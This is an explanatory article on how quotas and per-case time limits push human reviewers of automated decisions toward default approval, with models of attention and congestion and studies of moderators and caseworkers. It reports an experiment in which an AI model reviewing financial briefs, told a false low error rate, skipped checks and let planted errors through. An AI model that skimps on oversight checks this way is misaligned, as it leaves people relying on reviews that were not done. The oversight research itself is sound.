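# How productivity quotas and time limits per case lead human reviewers to approve automated decisions by default

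## What is default approval, and how is reviewers' work measured?

Default approval means accepting what an automated system proposes without checking it closely enough to notice a mistake. It can happen wherever software proposes a decision and a person has to confirm or reject it. On a social media platform, for example, a classifier, which is a program that sorts posts by whether they seem to break the rules, flags a video and sends it to a queue. A moderator opens the video, removes it or leaves it up, and moves on to the next item. A dashboard records how many items the moderator closes, the seconds spent on each, and the mistakes an auditor later finds. A moderator with about twenty seconds for the video can watch some of it and decide, or can glance at the flag and agree, and the two often look the same on the dashboard.

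Health insurers, call centers, patent offices and welfare agencies have similar arrangements but use different terms for them. Here, a reviewer is anyone who must confirm or reject a proposal, meaning a recommendation from software or from an earlier step in the process. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers change. Overrides often take more effort than approvals. The burden of disagreeing is the extra time, writing, clicks, supervisor approval or personal risk that an override brings. In public administration, the reviewer is often a street-level bureaucrat, the political scientists' term for a front-line public worker who applies policy to individual people with some discretion.

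Approving an automated recommendation can mean refusing somebody something. Many health insurers require prior authorization, a decision before treatment on whether the insurer will pay. When software recommends a denial, the case may go to a medical director, a physician the insurer employs to decide coverage cases, especially denials. If the medical director approves the recommendation, the patient is refused coverage. Similarly, approving a flag on an online platform deletes a person's post. Default approval therefore differs from leniency, and is the opposite of leniency where the system mostly recommends refusals.

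### Why a person is still in the process

Software could settle many of these cases alone, and often does. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reported that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them through automated detection, by the company's own figures. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would cut back its use of outside moderation firms. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models have already taken over roughly half of the review requests Meta used to send to people, and that the company plans to pass 90 percent for some types of content.

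Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to guard against risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider such oversight effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. They argue that when a reviewer's job is to catch errors, success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can spot them, and whether the available intervention works.

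Accountability is another motive for human review, because a person who signs a decision can explain it and answer for it. But Gaube and colleagues warn that some arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that its newest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts can be true, because a system that does better on average can still do poorly on rare or ambiguous posts. The comparison also depends on how much time the humans had.

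Organisations also have good reasons to care about speed. A flagged post usually stays visible until someone reviews it, so a slow review exposes more people to any harm it does. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a study by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, attributes the delay to limited staff and a large, fluctuating volume of referrals. Services respond by ranking the queue by likely harm. They could also hire more moderators, at a cost Ofcom calls potentially substantial. A patient waiting for prior authorization has an even clearer interest in a prompt answer.

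Deadlines add to the pressure. Adam Satariano and Mike Isaac of the New York Times described an early example in a 2021 article republished by the NZ Herald. Under a 2007 settlement with New York's attorney general, Facebook had to take down pornographic posts within 24 hours of a user flagging them. The volume soon overwhelmed the employees who policed content. Executives pushed for automation, and the company began looking at outsourcing.

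### What the dashboard counts

The simplest measure is the number of decisions a reviewer completes per hour, day or month. A quota requires reviewers to reach a set number. These counts are easy to collect because they need no extra review. They are usually among the first metrics a moderation team adopts, according to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a reference text from the Trust & Safety Professional Association.

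Handle time is the time from opening a case or call to closing it. Managers often use its average as a target. Some kinds of content take far longer to review than others, so teams mostly average only across broadly similar reviews, according to TSPA. Some employers seem not to take that precaution. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), based on a confidential survey and direct outreach to workers, reports complaints that the scoring treats every decision as equally difficult. One moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region had to judge ambiguous posts about the war there at the usual speed, and lost bonus money.

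A third measure is the share of cases closed within a deadline, which is usually set in a service level agreement. Cases spend most of the time between a user's report and a decision waiting in a queue, so a missed deadline normally points to a backlog of undecided cases, and reviewers can miss deadlines badly even when they work fast.

None of these figures measures whether a decision was right. To measure that, an organisation needs a quality audit, in which a second reviewer or a specialist re-checks earlier decisions and computes an accuracy score. Employees said in the NZ Herald article that Accenture, the consulting firm that became Facebook's largest moderation contractor, could dismiss moderators who erred more than 5 percent of the time. The score depends on what the auditors compare decisions with, and it partly measures agreement with a machine when automated assessments count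 towards it. A former moderator in Nairobi told AlgorithmWatch that even disagreements with automated quality assessments could affect bonuses, shifts and job security.

The action rate, a standard industry measure, can be especially misleading. It is the share of closed items on which a reviewer did something, such as removing a post. TSPA describes a high rate as often desirable, since it can indicate that reviewers are spending their time on real violations. But in a queue of automated flags, where every flag amounts to a recommendation to remove, the action rate is the same as the approval rate, so a team that approves every flag without checking it scores 100 percent.

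The overturn rate is the share of decisions that the organisation reverses after a user appeals. Unlike an override, which happens before a decision takes effect, an overturn happens afterwards. A low overturn rate is also ambiguous, because the decisions may have been correct or users may have stopped appealing.

### Who sets the targets

Platforms contract out much of their moderation to outsourcing firms. These firms employ the moderators, but the platforms largely determine the training, tools and performance metrics, according to *The People Behind the Screens*, a 2025 report by UNI Global Union. UNI is an international federation of service-sector unions that campaigns against high quotas, so it has an interest in that claim.

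The Intercept's *Weeks After PTSD Settlement, Facebook Moderators Ordered to Spend More Time Viewing* (2020) describes internal emails in which Accenture managers told moderation teams that a new contract with Facebook dealt with production time, the hours per day that a moderator must spend actively reviewing. For teams handling images of child abuse, the requirement rose from 5.5 hours to 6.3. In the emails, this figure appears as a term of the contract, but who chose it remains in dispute. Facebook denied having increased its guidance on production hours for any partner, and Accenture's spokesperson said that Facebook had not instructed the firm to make a change. Satariano and Isaac reported that Accenture's monthly invoices to Facebook listed both the hours worked and the volume of content reviewed.

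Workers told AlgorithmWatch that employers use these numbers to decide reviewers' shifts, bonuses, contract renewals and discipline. Many of the moderators whom UNI Global Union interviewed said that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. A reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, found that moderators' opinions on how hard the targets were to meet varied significantly by company and team. Many thought the targets attainable, while others called them unsustainable. Several moderators had lost their jobs for missing them.

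### How a quota becomes a time budget

Any quota contains a limit on the time per case, whether or not anyone writes that limit down. The time budget is working time divided by the quota:

time budget = working time ÷ number of cases required

Moderators in India interviewed for *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) described a quota of 1,500 items. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves 19.2 seconds per item. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) puts the resulting time at 15 to 20 seconds.

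Dividing an eight-hour shift by 1,500 items slightly overstates the time available for each, since nobody reviews for eight hours without a pause. If the 1,500 items had to fit into the 6.3 production hours given in the Accenture emails, each would get 15.1 seconds. Even with the full eight hours, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 100 difficult items has only 12 seconds for each of the other 1,400. Moderators told UNI Global Union that they watch videos at double or triple speed to keep up, but a one-minute video at triple speed still takes 20 seconds, which is more than the average time per item in an eight-hour shift.

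Other workplaces allow more time per task. An expert interviewed for *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study for Germany's development agency GIZ, described a limit of 50 seconds per task, or 576 tasks in eight hours. A former Accenture moderator in Texas reported reviewing 500 to 700 posts a shift, or about 41 to 58 seconds per post if the shift lasted eight hours.

A growing backlog puts pressure on managers to cut the time budget for each item. Suppose twenty reviewers each close 1,500 items a day, 30,000 in all, while 33,000 arrive. The backlog grows by 3,000 a day, and after ten days a new item at the back of the queue waits a full day. Management can stop the growth by hiring two more reviewers, or by raising the classifier's threshold so that fewer items reach the queue, though some violations will then go unseen. It can also raise the quota to 1,650 items a day per reviewer, which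 adds nothing to the payroll but cuts the time budget to 17.5 seconds per item.

Whether 17 or 19 seconds is too short depends on the item. Obvious spam needs a second or two, while a satirical clip in a regional dialect might need several minutes and a search. UNI Global Union argues that automation leaves people with the more complex cases. If that is right, reviewers will find it harder to work carefully and still meet an unchanged quota as the classifier takes over the easy items.

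### Three explanations for quick agreement

Suppose that the reviewers in an office accept 98 percent of recommendations, most of them within seconds. They may want to check properly but have too little time under the quota. They may trust the system too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants, and it can also affect reviewers who have plenty of time. Or the reviewers may be doing their job well, because the system is right nearly every time and a competent reviewer can see that at a glance.

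The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is checking cases or approving them by default. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides only those 20 approves 98 percent. A reviewer who overrides 20 cases at random also approves 98 percent, but on average catches fewer than one error. A third reviewer who approves everything still passes a quality audit that allows 5 percent errors, because only 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong. To tell these reviewers apart, an investigator has to know how each of them handled the 20 wrong recommendations.

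The remedies also differ. If reviewers lack time, a lower quota should help them catch more errors. If they trust the system too much, extra minutes may change little because they see no reason to use them. If the system is reliable enough to justify that trust, a lower quota mostly adds cost and delay. Gaube and colleagues describe the aim as appropriate reliance, which means intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting a system that works well. They write that productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance can undermine oversight.

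In a real office, trust in the system and lack of time are likely to act together. A reviewer who has just seen 49 correct recommendations in a row has some reason to trust the fiftieth, and with only 19 seconds has little chance to check whether it is correct.

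## How can a time target turn checking into confirming?

A careful review takes a certain amount of time, and an office has only so many reviewer hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as a condition that must hold if review is to be more than nominal:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases that arrive in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs to review one case as thoroughly as the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Moderators in India described a quota of 1,500 items. If a proper review takes one minute, V × L is 25 hours per reviewer, while C is an eight-hour shift.

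When V × L exceeds C, the backlog grows unless the organisation adds staff or reviewers spend less time on each case than it needs. Deadlines make a backlog hard to tolerate, and a fixed payroll rules out new staff. A quota then fixes how many cases each reviewer must close, so reviewers can adjust only how thoroughly they check each one.

Lost depth is also the hardest of these to notice. Suppose the system decides V cases, errs with probability p, and reviewers detect a share d of its errors. The organisation learns of V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). Hurried review lowers d, so the number of recorded errors falls as the review gets worse. A manager who reads only the error log could conclude that the system has improved.

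Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. It has some support from evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more when they have fewer hours per application. But L depends on how thorough a review the institution requires, so a manager can satisfy the inequality on paper by deciding that a case needs less time.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer has the Indian moderators' 19.2 seconds per case. The other figures in this example are invented to show how the times add up. Opening a case and confirming the recommendation takes 5 seconds, and checking the recommendation adds 60 seconds. The system errs in 5 percent of cases, and a check finds 80 percent of the errors. When a check finds an error, the reviewer overrides the recommendation and writes a note, which adds another 180 seconds.

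The reviewer can't check everything, so suppose they check a share f of the cases, picked at random, and confirm the rest. A check leads to an override 4 percent of the time (80 percent of 5 percent), so the notes add an average of 7.2 seconds per check. The average time per case is then:

5 + f × (60 + 7.2) seconds

This equals 19.2 seconds when f is about 0.21, so the reviewer can check about 21 percent of cases and catch about 17 percent of the errors. In a shift of 1,500 cases with 75 errors, the reviewer checks roughly 317 cases and overrides about 13 decisions, and about 62 errors go through.

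If overrides didn't require a note, they would take no longer than approvals. The reviewer could then check about 24 percent of cases and catch about 19 percent of the errors, which is a small gain. Most checks find no error but still take a minute each, so the time spent checking matters far more than the time spent on notes. This is true only if the system is fairly accurate. If it erred in 30 percent of cases, requiring the note would cut the share of errors caught from 19 percent to 11 percent.

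The note matters much more to a reviewer who has just found something doubtful. The reviewer has already used the minute of checking, so approving the case takes no extra time, while overriding it takes another 180 seconds, more than nine times the budget for one case. Each case that the reviewer confirms in 5 seconds saves 14.2 seconds against the budget, so it takes about 13 unchecked confirmations to make up the time for one note. In the calculation above, reviewers write the note every time. If they let half of the errors they find through to avoid writing it, they correct only about 9 percent of all errors, even though they have time to check slightly more cases.

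Doubling the time limit per case more than doubles the share of errors reviewers catch, because they spend the first 5 seconds opening and confirming the case, whatever the limit.

| Time budget per case | Cases checked | Errors caught | Errors caught if overrides need no note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2 seconds | 21% | 17% | 19% |
| 38.4 seconds | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 72.2 seconds | 100% | 80% | 80% |

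The organisation would need twice as many reviewers to double the time allowed per case for the same queue, and nearly four times as many to check every case. Even then, the checks would miss a fifth of the errors.

Real reviewers can do much better by choosing which cases to check instead of picking them at random. Suppose half of the errors are in the 15 percent of cases that look odd at a glance. A reviewer who checks only those cases needs an average of 17.6 seconds per case, which fits within the original budget, and catches 40 percent of all errors. A tight quota therefore does the most harm when wrong recommendations are hard to tell from right ones at a glance.

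### Speed is visible on every case

A reviewer who confirms all 1,500 cases at 5 seconds each finishes in two hours and five minutes, and 5 percent of the decisions are wrong. A reviewer who spends the rest of the shift checking lowers the error rate to about 4.2 percent. An auditor who re-examines 30 decisions from each should expect to find 1.5 errors from the first reviewer and 1.25 from the second. The auditor can barely tell the two apart from these samples, while the count of closed cases includes every case they handled.

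Economists have a standard model of this problem. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy signals of the results. The employer pays a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on those signals. The worker then tries to maximise:

expected pay − personal cost of effort − ½ × r × variance of pay

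Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the case where the cost of effort depends only on the worker's total attention, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. They give the example of piece rates in production, where workers may raise volume and let quality fall if volume is easy to measure and quality is not.

An employer should therefore reward speed less when accuracy is harder to measure. The best contract can even be a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good, objective measure of output. The employer could instead pay more for accuracy, but if a bonus depends on whether an auditor happens to find one error or two, the worker's pay depends partly on luck, which is the last term in the formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can also encourage a task by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. For a review team, this means relaxing the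 quota, which encourages checking without anyone having to measure it.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". His example was the bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

The lecture also describes conditions under which something like a quota works perfectly. A diligent worker must be certain to produce some minimum output, and the measured output must be what the employer wants. The employer can then get the right amount of effort by paying a flat wage for output that meets the minimum and punishing anything below it. But in content moderation, a diligent reviewer can miss the quota after a run of difficult posts, and a reviewer who checks nothing easily meets it.

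Audits are still worth having. Under what Holmström calls the informativeness principle, even a noisy extra signal has value if it carries information about the worker's conduct that the first signal lacks. He also accepts that people put in some base level of effort without any incentive. Many reviewers presumably care about getting cases right and would check without a bonus, but the quota still limits them by taking away the time to do it.

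### Long queues and scarce attention

Besides pay, the wait for other people can be a reason to check less. *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments*, a seminar abstract, gives the example of a triage nurse who can order one more test for a patient. The test is likely to improve the diagnosis, but it makes everyone else wait longer.

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, worked out how someone in this position should behave. A server faces a stream of customers of two types and runs a series of imperfect tests on each one. The best policy is to keep testing only while the server's belief that the customer is of a given type stays within an interval. Under some further conditions, the interval shrinks as congestion grows. For example, a reviewer might keep looking until 98 percent sure when nobody is waiting, but settle for 85 percent when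 the queue is long.

Reviewers of automated recommendations rarely start from an even guess. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer is 95 percent sure before opening the case. If the queue is long enough to bring the upper end of the interval below 95 percent, it is optimal not to check at all. Alizamir and colleagues also found that congestion can make it optimal to settle on one type even though the test results indicate the other. For example, a reviewer could notice something wrong and approve anyway, because that single result is too weak to outweigh the starting belief and further tests would hold up the queue.

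In this model, stopping early is the best policy for everyone because delay does harm. This partly justifies default approval during a rush. It gives much weaker support to a fixed quota, because the best policy in the model is to investigate more when the queue is short, while a quota sets the same pace even on a quiet day.

People don't follow the model closely. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory test in which participants stopped investigating too soon when there was little congestion and too late when there was a lot. Both accuracy and delays were worse than they could have been. A long queue may therefore shorten investigations less than the model predicts. A target enforced by a manager could have a stronger effect, but the experiment's published abstract doesn't describe one.

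Another model puts the limit in the reviewer's head. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Human and Machine*, use rational inattention, a theory in which people decide how much information to take in and each bit of it has a mental cost. Let λ be that cost relative to the value of a correct decision. A person stops examining cases altogether, and always gives the same answer, once their confidence in that answer exceeds:

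e^(1/λ) ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)

The threshold is 98.2 percent when λ is 0.25 and 88.1 percent when λ is 0.5. A reviewer of a system that is right 95 percent of the time will therefore examine cases at the lower λ and approve everything at the higher one. If time pressure raises λ by making attention harder to give, as the model supposes, a moderately tighter quota can end checking completely, even for a reviewer with no automation bias.

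But in the same model from *Human and Machine*, machine input always improves overall accuracy, and it can make people think harder, especially when they are short of time. ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023) gives the example of a doctor under time pressure dealing with a rare disease.

Putting made-up numbers into the paper's formulas shows why. Suppose that 10 percent of patients are ill and λ is 0.5. Without the machine, the doctor is 90 percent sure that any patient is healthy, which is above the threshold, so the doctor declares everyone healthy and misses every sick patient. Now suppose a machine correctly clears 80 percent of the patients and flags the rest, half of whom are ill. The doctor has to think about the flagged patients, which takes effort the doctor didn't spend before. Errors fall from 10 percent of patients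 to about 2.4 percent, but half of those errors are false alarms, which the doctor never raised before.

An organisation that installs software and cuts the time budget because reviewers will have less to think about may therefore be making a mistake.

### When the reviewer trusts the system too much

Boyacı and colleagues assume that the reviewer knows how reliable the machine is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, October 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, examines what happens when the reviewer misjudges the machine's reliability. The reviewers in the experiment were AI models, and Lijo states that the results are not direct evidence about people.

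The paper starts with a mathematical model of checking. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and an error the reviewer misses takes up c minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above κ ÷ (c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is 0.85 percent, so a system that is wrong in 5 percent of cases clearly needs checking.

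However, a missed error often harms someone other than the reviewer. If it is only as bad for the reviewer as losing 30 minutes, the same formula gives a threshold of 25 percent, and a reviewer protecting their own time would not check that system at all. The threshold also rises when repairing an error takes longer, for example because every override requires a long note.

In the experiment, one AI model drafted short financial briefs on three companies, and another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed them. Lijo planted wrong figures in some of the drafts. The reviewing model could look up the true figures one line at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average whenever the error rate was above 4.5 percent.

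In the main comparison, 30 percent of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it checked in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 percent, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, skipped checking entirely in 29 of 40 reviews, and let wrong figures through in 22.5 percent of briefs. Using the time values in the instructions, relying on the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes for missed errors.

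The model corrected the wrong figure in every review where it looked up a line that exposed the error. Errors got through only when it looked at no such line, so it hadn't become more lenient about what it saw. Lijo's warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The study is small, and a model that follows the prices in its prompt is very different from a tired moderator. But the study separates looking less from judging less strictly, which are usually hard to tell apart in a real office's records. A quota makes misplaced trust harder to detect because reviewers who trust too much also meet the target most easily.

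### When AI agents produce the work

So far V has been the number of posts or claims, which mostly come from people. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks over many steps, can raise V much faster. Suppose an agent makes 40 changes a day to a company's software and each needs 12 minutes of review. That fills one reviewer's eight-hour day. If the company adds a second such agent but no reviewers, the reviewer has 6 minutes per change, even though no manager has set a quota.

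In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation. They describe reviewers who trust the output too much, then tire of repeated approval requests until they approve by reflex, and who may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. They warn that this can happen unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

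Hiring has a limited effect if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year. Naito shows that, in that case, any initial surplus of reviewer time eventually runs out if capacity grows only by a constant amount each year. If the workload grows 30 percent a year, doubling an otherwise fixed review staff postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years, unless growth slows.

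Naito's argument applies to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications. Filings at the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November figure, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. Naito excludes settings where the institution controls its own caseload, such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff. A company that runs its own agents is closer to the medical setting than to the patent office, because it decides how many to run.

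Reid and colleagues therefore propose that organisations set a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, rather than give each review less time.

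## What does research on front-line officials say about coping with too many cases?

Teachers, police officers and welfare workers had more cases than they could handle properly long before software began proposing decisions to them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) argued that these jobs share conditions that produce the same habits in very different offices. Workers never have the time or staff to do what the rules require. Demand for the service grows with the supply. The agency's goals are vague or conflict with each other, and a worker's performance is hard to measure. Most clients can't go elsewhere, so their complaints have little influence.

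Lipsky writes that agencies count things such as arrests per month for police officers and cases opened and closed for social workers. He objects that such counts have nothing to do with whether the worker acted appropriately. He also cites an observer who watched a criminal court handle 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less each.

Lipsky limits the theory to places where these conditions hold. He says lawyers whose office limited them to four or five cases at a time would behave differently. Content moderators and insurers' medical directors are mostly private employees who never meet the people they decide about, so applying the theory to them is partly an analogy. But they face the same shortage of time, unreliable measures and clients who cannot go elsewhere.

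### Why more staff may not mean more time per case

Lipsky compares public services to the Long Island Expressway. Engineers added lanes to relieve rush-hour traffic into New York, but the new lanes attracted more drivers and the jams returned with more cars. Calls to the city's 911 line similarly rose so much that New York campaigned for people to use it less.

Official caseloads can hide how little attention each case gets. A legal services lawyer in the 1970s might have represented 80 to 100 clients while actively working for about a dozen. If the office hires another lawyer, each lawyer's caseload shrinks, but each still works on about a dozen cases at once. The office therefore serves more people, but the average client gets no more time.

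Even when workload falls, the reduction may be too small to matter. In a school with 300 pupils in classes of 30, adding one teacher reduces the average class to about 27. Doing the same across a school system would take 10 percent more teachers. Lipsky doubts that pupils would notice much difference, and suggests that practice may improve only once the load falls below some threshold. In the worked example above, however, the reviewer could check a few more cases with every extra second. If Lipsky is right, a modest cut in a quota could have no measurable effect, and that result wouldn't prove that time is unimportant.

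The argument about demand applies to some automated review queues more than others. Users might file more reports if they saw faster answers, but classifier flags increase when people post more or when the company changes the classifier. Managers therefore have more control over the number of flags than a welfare office has over the number of people who come in.

### How workers cope

An agency that can't charge for its service can still make it harder to get. In *Rationing Services*, a chapter of the book, Lipsky describes a New York welfare office that closed its doors at noon because it couldn't process any more Medicaid applicants that day. Seven centers in the city cut their acceptance rate for new welfare cases by 17 percent, partly by demanding more documents. In Boston, housing inspectors had to make several attempts to reach a tenant who had complained. Some got good at telephoning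 when nobody was likely to be home, and they could drop the case after three failed visits.

Workers also save time by sorting people into familiar categories. Carl Hosticka, whose research Lipsky reports, studied lawyers' interviews with poor clients in two legal services offices. The lawyers filled in a general form, then a second one the office secretary had picked as likely to fit the case. Clients kept trying to tell the story their own way. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. Lipsky points out that if an office asks only about its existing categories, it will find that nearly everyone fits one.

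Another habit is creaming, or choosing the clients most likely to succeed by the agency's own measure. Lipsky compared it to battlefield triage, according to the Manhattan Institute. Upward Bound, a federal program that prepared poor students for college, encouraged its directors to admit high-risk applicants, but the directors had no reliable way to identify them and often took students with reasonable grades. If many of a project's students then went to college, the reason could have been good teaching or the selection of stronger applicants.

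The habit closest to default approval is letting someone else decide. Lipsky mentions doctors who informally left dosage decisions to ward attendants, and judges who left sentencing to probation officers. He uses the term "rubber-stamping" for accepting another person's judgment to avoid assessing the case independently, and lists it among the ways workers save time and effort. He doesn't suggest that these doctors and judges overestimated their subordinates' accuracy.

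Finally, workers lower their aims. A public defender who can take only a few cases to trial settles the rest, and a teacher who can't attend to every child takes satisfaction in the progress of a few. Lipsky argues that people defend these adjustments stubbornly because they make the job bearable. Some of the most idealistic recruits quit, leaving the agency with those least bothered by the gap between what they should do and what they do. A reviewer could similarly start by checking every case and come to see the job as catching only glaring mistakes.

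Lipsky briefly notes that officials without a quota have little reason to finish early, because a supervisor will give them another case, so they tend to let the work expand. Those with a quota, by contrast, can keep the time they save. A moderator whose software keeps sending new items until the shift ends can't gain free time by working faster, but a bonus for volume would give them a similar reason to hurry.

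### Why the routines become the policy

Lipsky held that these habits together are the agency's policy. Legislators and senior managers decide what an agency is supposed to do, but front-line officials have discretion, and supervisors see few of their decisions being made. Citizens experience the law through those decisions. When most officials in an office respond to the same pressure in the same way, their decisions form a pattern as regular as a written rule, even though legislators never approved it.

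Lipsky cited the example of Boston's schools, which in one year assigned 4,000 pupils to classes for the "retarded", the official term at the time, and classified only 70 as emotionally disturbed. Specialists would have expected the two conditions to be about equally common. Lipsky attributed the difference to which classes were available and which label school staff preferred.

The same reasoning applies to an insurer whose medical directors approve almost every denial that software recommends. The software's criteria are then the coverage policy that patients experience, even if the company promises in its manual that a physician will judge each case individually.

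For a more recent study, *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, most of them involved in running the risk assessments that American courts use to decide whom to release before trial. In Virginia, a pretrial officer has to interview the defendant in jail to complete the assessment. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined, to avoid arranging the interview. A public defender told Riley that a note about an uncooperative defendant "is used against the client", so if the officers were right, a false report could affect whether a defendant was released.

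### Pressure doesn't always make people faster

At a service center in Roxbury, Boston, overwhelmed staff prolonged interviews to delay seeing the next client and scheduled home visits to avoid intake duty. Lipsky, who takes the example from a study by Robert Perlman, treats these tactics as resistance to management. A strict quota would make them hard to sustain, so quotas can affect how staff cope as well as how much they need to cope.

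Later research also found officials using their discretion to help. In *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (2015), Lars Tummers and colleagues systematically reviewed studies published between 1981 and 2014 and sorted the behavior they found into three families. Officials may move towards clients, for example by bending a rule or giving up their own time. They may move away from clients by rationing services or relying on routines, or move against them by enforcing rules rigidly or becoming aggressive. Moving towards clients was the most common. The review counted examples in published research, so it can't show how often a typical official does each. Sympathy may also have less effect on a moderator who sees only a flagged post than on an official who meets clients.

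Evelyn Brodkin studied welfare offices in Chicago, where managers used performance targets. In *Policy Work* (2011), she argued that caseworkers look for a way to meet a target that their time and resources allow, rather than simply doing more of what it rewards. For example, a caseworker who must show that enough clients are in work-related activities can send people wherever there is a free place, whether or not it suits them. Similarly, a reviewer could meet an hourly quota by approving the automated recommendation.

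### What a recommendation on a screen changes

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), described how computers had changed large Dutch agencies, including those handling student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official deals with the citizen and decides the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters information into a program that structures and largely determines the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program decides routine cases, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer the public's questions. Much of the discretion passes from front-line officials to the people who design the software.

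Reviewers of automated recommendations work somewhere between the last two. In 1980, Lipsky thought society wasn't prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

Reviewing cases on a screen removes several of the older ways of coping. A moderator whose software assigns the next item can't close the office early or choose an easier case, and has to pick a category from someone else's menu. But it becomes much easier to let someone else decide, because Lipsky's judges needed a probation officer willing to work out a sentence, while a reviewer gets a recommendation with every case and can often accept it with a click. Lipsky's theory therefore suggests that under a tight quota, accepting the recommendation will become routine, even among reviewers who don't especially trust the software.

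### Child-welfare teams that ignored the score

One of the closest studies of officials using such software found that they hardly deferred to it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. At these meetings, teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The county had randomly given some teams access to a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal from the home within two years. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and those scoring 20 had a 35 percent chance.

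The teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and only then opened the score. When the score matched their own view, they said so and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question such a score. Mid-range scores annoyed people because the team had to either investigate or not. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant.

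When a score conflicted with the team's judgment, the caseworkers usually found reasons to dismiss it. They argued that the model relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to certain risk factors such as parental drinking, or lacked context. One team declined to investigate a report with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. Only two high scores, a 16 and a 20, changed a decision, and in both cases the team moved towards investigating. Across the reports, the researchers found no significant association between the score and the decision, which makes it unlikely that the teams were following the software.

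Some of the teams' objections were sound, since the model didn't use the new report. Others were mistaken, because caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score and the model didn't include them. The study doesn't establish whether the teams or the scores were right more often. A team that dismisses every score it disagrees with, without checking it, will miss the ones that should have changed its mind.

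The result is still compatible with much of Lipsky's theory. He wrote that workers tend not to hear information that contradicts the assumptions they rely on to get through the job, which fairly describes how these teams treated a surprising score. Accepting the score would also have saved them almost no time, because they had finished their main discussion before they saw it. They spent about 12 minutes on an average report, about 38 times the 19.2 seconds that the Indian moderators' quota allowed. The software gave them a risk score but didn't propose a decision, and their training had stressed that the score didn't require any particular action.

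The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

### Where officials follow the software

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line public workers about their use of algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgment. Less often they ignored it, and they rarely deferred to it. The interviews could understate deference, though, because people may be reluctant to admit that they simply do what the computer recommends.

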